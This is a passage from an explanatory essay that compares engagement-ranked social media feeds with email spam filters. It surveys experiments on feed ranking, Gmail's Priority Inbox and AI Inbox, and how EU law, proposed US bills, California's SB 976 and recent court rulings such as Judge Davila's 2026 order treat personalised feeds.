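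X's feed contains many rules besides engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, better isolated the effect of engagement ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with a chronological feed. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

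The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a lot. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

These experiments are better evidence about feeds' political side effects than about their objectives. A feed could waste people's time without changing their politics, or change their politics while giving them exactly what they asked for. The wellbeing result on X is the most relevant to objectives, since people engaged more without reporting better lives, but seven weeks may be too short to detect a small benefit or harm.

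### The case for engagement

Platforms have good reason to rank by engagement, because it keeps people coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several had kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In one such group at Twitter, dating from 2016, people saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for years is probably getting something out of it.

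Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this. In it, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of the user's real preferences than a long session is. But the user returns whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so retention is evidence only that the feed is better than nothing. The club member in the table still comes back when each visit is worth 1 point, although a less tempting feed would give them 10.

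Besides engagement, most platforms give weight to what Cunningham and colleagues call quality metrics, which rate the post itself regardless of who is looking at it. A spam score is one example.

Using these metrics can lower engagement at first but raise it later. Facebook stopped using some of them for a random group of users, which mainly affected its penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube lost 0.5 percent of viewing time within three weeks of demoting "trashy" videos, but had more than made up the loss after three months. A team relying on a two-week test would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

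Some platforms ask a small sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", then train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. The technique is the same as for predicting clicks, but the model predicts a stated judgement, much as a spam filter does. The predictions are imprecise, and one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation.

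A platform that replaced clicks with surveys would still have to choose which question to ask, because people often answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?"

Button presses can supply similar information. Facebook put a small X on each post so users could dismiss it, and used those dismissals to predict which posts people would dislike. The share of posts that people rated worth their time rose by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

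Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee interviewed alongside Stray, said that engagement nevertheless remained the dominant part of ranking. Making it less dominant need not reduce engagement much. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) used data from Reddit's main politics forum to estimate what would happen if its ranking favoured credible news publishers. The average user's share of engagement with highly credible publishers could rise by 6.8 percentage points, with a 2 percent loss in total engagement.

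A chronological feed doesn't predict behaviour, but it doesn't select for what people endorse either. An account that posts twenty times a day appears at the top twenty times, and a spammer can post far more often than a friend. In the 2020 election experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram when people switched to chronological feeds. Removing the whole ranking system can therefore remove a useful filter, though that filtering may not have come from engagement ranking, because Meta's normal ranking also included quality metrics.

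### An inbox that ranks like a feed

Google introduced Priority Inbox for Gmail in August 2010. *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) presented it as a way to handle the mail left after spam filtering, and Search Engine Land's *Gmail Priority Inbox* likened it to "a spam filter in reverse". It is a good test of whether the objective separates filters from feeds, because it handles email, like a spam filter, but predicts behaviour, like an engagement-ranked feed.

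Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain that the system estimates the probability that the user will act on an email within a certain time, for example by opening it or replying. This is engagement in the same sense as on X. The estimate comes from hundreds of features, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. One set of weights applies to all users and another captures how a particular user differs from them. The system adds the two results to get a score, *s*, and converts it into a probability:

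probability of action = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the shared weights give the running club's email a score of −1, because most people ignore club announcements. With that score alone, the chance that a member acts on the email would be 27 percent. If the member usually answers the secretary, their personal weights might add 2, raising the score to 1 and the probability to 73 percent. Gmail then compares the score with the user's own threshold to decide whether to mark the email as important.

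The engineers soon found that opening an email was a poor guide to whether a user would want it at the top, because users opened a lot of mail that was "interesting" but not "important". Kleinberg and colleagues later described the same problem. Users also differed widely in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and nothing in their behaviour revealed this preference. Google therefore let users correct the labels by hand. The system gave these corrections extra weight, and when a user kept correcting it in the same direction, it immediately adjusted their threshold for marking mail as important.

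Google also used about 160,000 of these corrections to test the system. With the shared weights alone, the system's labels differed from the users' labels 45 percent of the time. Personal weights reduced this to 38 percent, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31 percent. These error rates are higher than for email in general because people mostly correct a label when it is wrong.

Google judged Priority Inbox by how much time it saved users, whereas a social media company would normally count a drop in time spent as a loss. About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6 percent less time reading email, and 13 percent less time reading unimportant email, than colleagues who received similar amounts. Takacsi-Nagy (2010) reported in *A Priority Inbox update* that typical Priority Inbox users spent 15 percent less time reading email than other Gmail users. Some of this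 gap may reflect differences between the people who turned the feature on and those who didn't.

Two systems can predict the same thing for different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can have an objective: the company's overall goals, a team's goals over several months, the results used to decide whether to launch a change, and the quantities in the ranking formula. Priority Inbox's formula resembles a feed's, but Google's reports of time saved suggest a different goal at a higher level.

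The supply of messages also matters. Once people have read the day's email, nothing is left to rank, whereas a feed can always find another post by a stranger. A tempting email can waste a few minutes, but an inbox is less able than a feed to sustain the long second phase in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep viewing after they have lost interest.

### Gmail's AI Inbox

In January 2026 Google announced AI Inbox, which summarises a user's email and lists things to do. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies the people who matter most to the user by how often the user emails them, whether they are in the user's contacts and what relationship it can infer from their messages. It puts urgent items, such as a bill due the next day, at the top. Google released it to testers first, and in February began bringing several of the new Gmail features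 to business customers (Barnes, 2026, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*).

A system that reads the bill can in principle rank it highly even for someone who never opens bills. That would move the system from predicting behaviour towards judging what the user ought to see. The user might be grateful, but the system would no longer be applying a judgement the user had stated. Google's announcement doesn't explain how the system weighs a close friend's invitation against a dentist's reminder, or what its engineers train it to maximise.

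Google has its own interests in the inbox. It shows ads in free Gmail accounts and wants people to use its AI models. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI users* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Gmail's head of product described a plan to turn the service into a "proactive" assistant for its 3 billion users. Political pressure also affects Gmail, and Google now gives verified campaigns special treatment. Companies that run spam filters, like those that run ranked feeds, therefore have interests of their own. Google's interests mostly coincide with the user's when it filters ordinary spam, because junk costs Google money to process and drives users away. They can diverge more easily in a ranked feed, since a company that sells ads may gain from a visit that the user regrets.

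### A scale with two ends

The systems' different objectives explain more about why people react differently to spam filters and feeds than determinism or secrecy does. They explain why people complain that a feed can predict someone's behavior perfectly and still serve them badly, a complaint hardly anyone makes about a spam filter. But a difference in kind also requires a clear boundary, and ranking formulas don't provide one.

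Suppose a platform combines predicted engagement with predicted answers to a survey, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the survey a share *w* of the total weight:

score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × survey answer

The coach's post might get 0.8 for engagement and 0.3 on the survey, and the sunrise photo 0.6 on both. The coach's post then ranks first when *w* is below 0.4, and the photo ranks first when it is above 0.4. Other pairs of posts would swap at different values or not at all. As engineers raise *w* from 0 to 1, the feed gradually changes from predicting behaviour to predicting judgements, and no single value makes it a different kind of system. Existing feeds are well towards the engagement end, most spam filters are near the judgement end, and Priority Inbox, with its manual corrections, is in between.

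How far a feed could move along this scale depends partly on whether users can state what they want from it. A person can call an email spam without considering the rest of the inbox. But the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. A user might welcome one post about an election and be tired of the subject by the tenth, even if all ten are equally good. Users can't fully express that preference by pressing a button on a single post, so a platform that wanted to rank by their judgements would still have to guess some of them.

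## Where the law draws the line

A law can't treat the difference between filters and feeds as only a matter of degree, because companies have to know whether it applies to their products. Legislators and judges have used several criteria to draw the line. Under the European Union's AI Act, the criterion is who wrote a system's rules. Under several other laws, it is what information the system uses about the individual user. American courts consider whether a feed expresses anyone's opinion.

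### Rules that people wrote

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the popular contrast between fixed rules and learned behaviour. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. If spam filters followed fixed rules and feeds did not, this test would separate them.

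Most modern spam filters meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, as engagement-ranked feeds do. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition use a spam detector that learns from labelled emails as an example of supervised learning. Graham's word-counting filter and Gmail's neural one both fit this description. SpamAssassin running only its hand-written rules probably falls outside the definition, but switching on its word-counting test would probably bring it in.

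The guidelines exclude software that only sorts or filters data by set criteria, so they should also exclude a reverse-chronological feed and a simple feed that puts Dia's latest post first because Nicole has liked Dia's posts most often.

Being classed as an AI system under the EU's AI Act changes little for a spam filter or a feed. When the Act came into force in August 2024, the European Commission named both recommender systems and spam filters as examples of minimal-risk AI, on which the Act imposes no obligations. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 to class the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law left them out of that category. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could still apply to a feed in an extreme case.

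### Disclosure and profiling

The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act defines a recommender system as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or determine its order, so even a reverse-chronological feed counts. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. One sentence would be enough for a reverse-chronological feed, and a platform with an engagement-ranked feed could probably comply without publishing exact weights.

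Article 38 goes further for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour. X's predictions about what the running club member will like are a clear example. The usual alternative is a reverse-chronological feed, but a feed ranked by engagement would also qualify if it showed everyone the same chart of the most-liked posts, because it would make no predictions about individuals.

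Neither article covers email spam filters, because an email service is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act. The Act treats email as communication among a limited number of people chosen by the sender. If Article 38 did cover email, Google would probably have to offer a filter that ignored each user's history, because a filter trained on one person's choices predicts what that person wants.

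The law covers spam on platforms. When a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules, Article 17 generally requires the platform to give the author reasons, unless the post is deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

A Dutch case in 2025 tested how easy it must be to use a feed without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made that feed hard to reach and switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. Meta had two weeks to comply before facing a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling came in summary proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal. The court objected that the design interfered with users' free choice, an objection that would apply equally if users could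 predict every post in the profiled feed.

### Data that users supply on purpose

US senators first introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019. It would have let platforms keep using "opaque" algorithms if they told users about them and offered an "input-transparent" version. Under the bill, an algorithm is opaque if it ranks information using data about the user that they did not expressly provide for that purpose. Search terms and saved preferences count as expressly provided, but browsing history and inferences about the user do not. Later versions of the bill also count followed accounts as expressly provided.

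A reverse-chronological feed passes this test and X's feed fails it. The rule that puts Dia first also fails, even though anyone could understand it, because Nicole presumably liked those posts to please Dia, not to instruct the platform. A feed that ranked posts for everyone by how GPT-4o scored the writing would pass, even though nobody can follow the model's calculations.

The bill covered public-facing websites and apps, so it might not have reached private mailboxes. If it had, pressing Gmail's spam button would probably count as deliberately giving the filter data, whereas opening an email would not. Strangers' complaints would not affect whether a filter was "input-transparent", since they are not data about the recipient. A secret neural network trained only on other people's reports could therefore qualify.

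California took a similar approach in 2024 with SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Nelson (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, explains that the term covers other users' media that a service recommends, selects or prioritises using information provided by the user or otherwise associated with the user or their device.

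This definition of an "addictive feed" doesn't mention addiction, engagement or machine learning. It would cover a feed that ranked posts by predicting how each teenager would answer "Is this post worth your time?", but not a chart of the most-liked posts that was the same for every user, even if teenagers couldn't stop looking at it.

Read literally, the definition also covers a reverse-chronological feed, because the list of accounts a teenager follows is information associated with that teenager. The exemptions solve this problem. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), they include media that the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, media from a creator the user requested, and requests to block or prioritise media. Following an account or muting the word "marathon" would presumably qualify. A like is harder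 to argue for as an unambiguous request for more posts by the same person.

Other exemptions cover privacy and accessibility settings, searches unconnected to the user's identity, and direct, private communications between users. The last of these keeps most email outside the definition. Without it, a spam filter that had learned from a teenager's own choices would fit the definition quite well, since it selects messages using information about that teenager. A shop's newsletter to 10,000 people is not obviously a private communication, but someone who has reported it as spam has arguably asked the service to block it.

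| Test | Learned spam filter | Reverse-chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed with personal predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: does it do more than follow rules people wrote? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digital Services Act: does it profile users of a platform? | Email is not covered | No | Yes |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act: does it use data users did not provide for ranking? | Depends on the signals | No | Yes |
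| SB 976: does it select media using information about the user? | Often, but mostly exempt | Yes, but exempt | Yes |

The Digital Services Act and SB 976 both restrict personalised feeds but largely leave email filters alone. The reason is that email is private communication, not that the filters select content differently.

### What the Supreme Court left open

Any American law on feeds also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects speech, including some choices about which messages from other people to publish. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on social media feeds and had not considered what else the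 laws might cover.

The laws might cover spam filtering, among other things. American Action Forum's *Moody v. NetChoice Implications for Speech Regulation* mentions Gmail's filters for incoming messages as an example. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, notes that the majority did not decide whether a state could ban viewpoint discrimination in Gmail or direct messages.

In the majority's guidance on feeds, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that platforms make expressive choices when they use their own content standards to decide which posts to display and in what order. But footnote 5 explained that the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows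 users whatever it predicts they will like.

Barrett also questioned whether a human being has chosen to remove posts if a company lets a large language model decide which ones are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's reasoning, pointed out that even the people who build AI models don't really understand why the models decide as they do. In *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Tech Justice Law Project* (2025), filed in support of California, the privacy group EPIC counts four justices who suggested that machine learning might weaken a company's claim to be expressing itself.

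Footnote 5 could separate feeds from spam filters because it concerns what an algorithm responds to. The doubt about machine learning applies to Gmail's neural filter as much as to X's ranking model, so it can't separate the two. If anything, it fits the filter better, because Barrett's example was a model that removes messages.

### "Merely a mirror"

NetChoice also sued over SB 976, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In September 2025 the court ruled that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on behalf of individual members, because judges would need to know how each company's feed worked. In *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025), EPIC took this as a sign that companies must now support such claims with detailed evidence. The judges described a spectrum, with feeds that express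 a platform's own message at one end and feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences at the other. They did block the part of SB 976 that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

Meta, YouTube and TikTok then filed their own suits in November 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025). On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California refused to block the feed rules while the cases continued.

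Each company had argued that its feed carried a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies' models predict what is interesting from each user's history and other data, rather than the companies deciding it, so the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. He quoted the *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which argues that such systems evaluate users instead of messages and select posts without regard to what they mean.

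The companies pointed out that employees develop and monitor the algorithms and chose to maximise engagement. Davila replied that human involvement can't turn something with no message into expression. He adopted California's comparison to filling in a blank, in which a platform's staff write the sentence "We are showing you ___ because we think it will interest you" and the user's data supply the missing words. Staff supply those words themselves when they write a rule against nudity.

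The comparison works less well for a value model, because a platform's staff choose the weights. X's August 2026 weights narrowed the coach's lead over the sunrise photo, although the predictions about the club member stayed the same. The staff therefore help to fill the blank, but they choose between kinds of reaction rather than subjects or opinions, and Davila's reasoning implies that this isn't enough.

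### Moderation and personalisation

The companies' other main argument was that personalising a feed can't be separated from moderation, which *Moody* treated as expressive. Davila examined their systems step by step and disagreed. Each company first applies its community standards, removing, labelling or demoting some content. It then ranks what is left using predictions about each user.

Davila found two main differences between moderation and ranking. Moderation keeps some content from ever reaching the ranking step. It also has what he called a "moral valence", since a company that bans hate speech is telling users that hate speech is bad, while a company that shows someone a series of cat videos isn't expressing an opinion about cats.

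He also compared SB 976 with laws that the Supreme Court had struck down. Florida once required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised, and Massachusetts courts ordered the organisers of a parade to include a group whose message they did not want to convey. In both cases the state forced someone to carry a message. SB 976 doesn't require platforms to show any particular post, and they can still remove posts they dislike. Minors can search for anything that would have appeared in their feeds.

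Every large platform moderates its feed, which creates a problem for footnote 5. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by the Harvard law student Zhao, cites the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who think almost no feed responds "solely" to users' actions. Davila avoided this problem by ruling that one expressive element doesn't make the whole feed expressive. Under that ruling, the law can restrict personalisation while leaving moderation alone.

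His reasoning, oddly, puts the two kinds of feed on one side and at least part of the spam filter on the other. A reverse-chronological feed is not expressive either, according to a passage from Alito that Davila quotes. An ordinary spam filter keeps out messages that fail a standard, so it resembles moderation. But Gmail's filter learned much of its standard from users' reports and adjusts to each user's choices, so it also partly mirrors its users. Nobody has asked Davila to rule on email, but campaigns have already sued over Gmail's filter, so a court may eventually have to decide.

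### Is demotion moderation?

In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Mike Masnick attacks the ruling and argues that moderation continues after a platform allows content on its site. Platforms have written policies for content that they allow but don't want to promote. Meta has long called this "reduce", and YouTube has a policy on "borderline" videos, which stay on the site but aren't recommended. These policies are human judgements about what is good or bad, and companies apply them within the ranking system.

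Davila noted that a recommender may promote content that violates its owner's standards, such as posts encouraging self-harm, and he took this as evidence that the two processes differ. Masnick draws the opposite conclusion, because staff fix the problem by changing the ranking system to demote those posts.

Davila twice includes demotion in his description of moderation, though he places it in the first step, before ranking. EPIC also counts it as moderation when a company lowers the rank of posts that break its policies. EPIC answers arguments like Masnick's by saying that a company could stop using behavioural data without changing those policies, even if one feed currently combines the two.

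Suppose a platform decides that the coach's post calling stretching a waste of time is bad health advice, and halves its score. Using X's August weights and ignoring its other rules, the score falls from 0.093 to about 0.047, so the sunrise photo comes first with 0.077. The halving reflects the platform's opinion of the post and is the same for every viewer, while the original scores come from predictions about one member. If that member were a minor, SB 976 could stop the platform from using the predictions but still allow the penalty. The platform could apply the penalty in a reverse-chronological feed, for example, by treating the post as twelve hours older than it is.

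The same ranking system can judge posts and predict users' behaviour, and the two steps can still be separated. Masnick's objection defeats a distinction between removing posts and ranking them, but not one between these two steps.

Some rules, however, combine a judgement about content with information about the viewer. X hides posts with certain spam labels, but only from people who don't follow the author. X also gives a large negative weight to the predicted chance that a viewer will report a post. Its staff chose to disfavour posts that people report, but the prediction concerns one viewer's behaviour. SB 976's protection for moderation might cover the first rule, and its restriction on personal data seems to cover the second, but neither case is clear.

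Zhao proposes another line, between recommenders that use features of the videos themselves, such as their subject or length, and those that use only the record of how people interacted with them. Zhao argues that a recommender that uses only interactions and aims for engagement can't be passing on the company's views about content. But this line would give some protection to the systems Masnick describes, since a ranker that demotes borderline videos has to identify them somehow. Zhao's conclusion about TikTok rests on the Illinois attorney general's allegation that its system gives no weight to the features of videos. If TikTok proves otherwise, the argument no longer applies. Spam filters that use the words of an email would be on the expressive side of this line, although a filter that relied only on complaints would not.

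### Giving people what they want

Masnick also objects to the idea of the mirror itself. He argues that deciding what will interest someone is a judgement, and one that publishers make all the time. Tabloids and pulp novels give readers what they are likely to enjoy, with or without a moral message, and the First Amendment protects them. Davila relied on a Supreme Court ruling that protects moral judgements about art and literature, but that doesn't mean other judgements are unprotected.

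Zhao discusses a related argument by the legal scholar Stuart Benjamin about cable television. Cable operators chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and the Supreme Court treated their choices as speech. Zhao replies that a person who chooses a popular channel still knows what is on it and can't help judging it. EPIC makes the same point about librarians, who know at least the titles of the books they recommend to children. It also compares a personalised feed to a tailored suit. The suit may fit perfectly, but the tailor has no free-speech right to sell it on the grounds that it conveys the message "this is the best fit for you".

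Zhao's stronger reply is that the companies' argument would protect too much. If "you will find this relevant" counts as a message, the operator of a reverse-chronological feed could claim to be sending it too. This somewhat weakens the companies' broadest claim, but it doesn't address the point that people at X favour some kinds of conversation over others by setting the weights.

Masnick's worry about the consequences is harder to dismiss, because search engines also rank other people's material by predicting what users will find relevant. SB 976 exempts many searches, but a later law could leave that exemption out. If personalised ranking isn't speech, the First Amendment would offer search companies less protection against such a law. Masnick also finds it backwards that a platform should have more freedom to delete a post than to recommend one. Davila would answer that SB 976 limits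 the use of personal data and leaves platforms free to recommend the same post to everyone.

### Where the cases stand

State trial judges have mostly taken a view similar to Davila's. By Zhao's count, attorneys general in at least ten jurisdictions have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss. Judges in New York, Illinois and North Carolina relied partly on *Moody*'s exception for feeds that reflect users' choices. Others avoided the question by focusing on features such as endless scrolling, which can cause harm whatever the videos contain. These rulings are weak evidence about how TikTok's feed works, because judges at this stage assume the complaint's factual allegations are true.

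In March 2026 a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for $375 million after finding that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective product design in a suit by a plaintiff who said the platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. In June the Los Angeles judge refused a new trial, ruling that the verdict concerned the platforms' design and not the content they carried.

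Davila's order is preliminary, and he acknowledged that further evidence could show that the feed rules are unconstitutional. The companies appealed. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that on August 21 he refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. They took the request to the Ninth Circuit and repeated it on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

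MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) describes the latest reported step, an October 6 filing in which California urges the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions and calls personalised feeds addictive and harmful to children. Until January 1, 2027, SB 976 applies only to users a platform knows are minors. From then on, it is due to cover everyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult.
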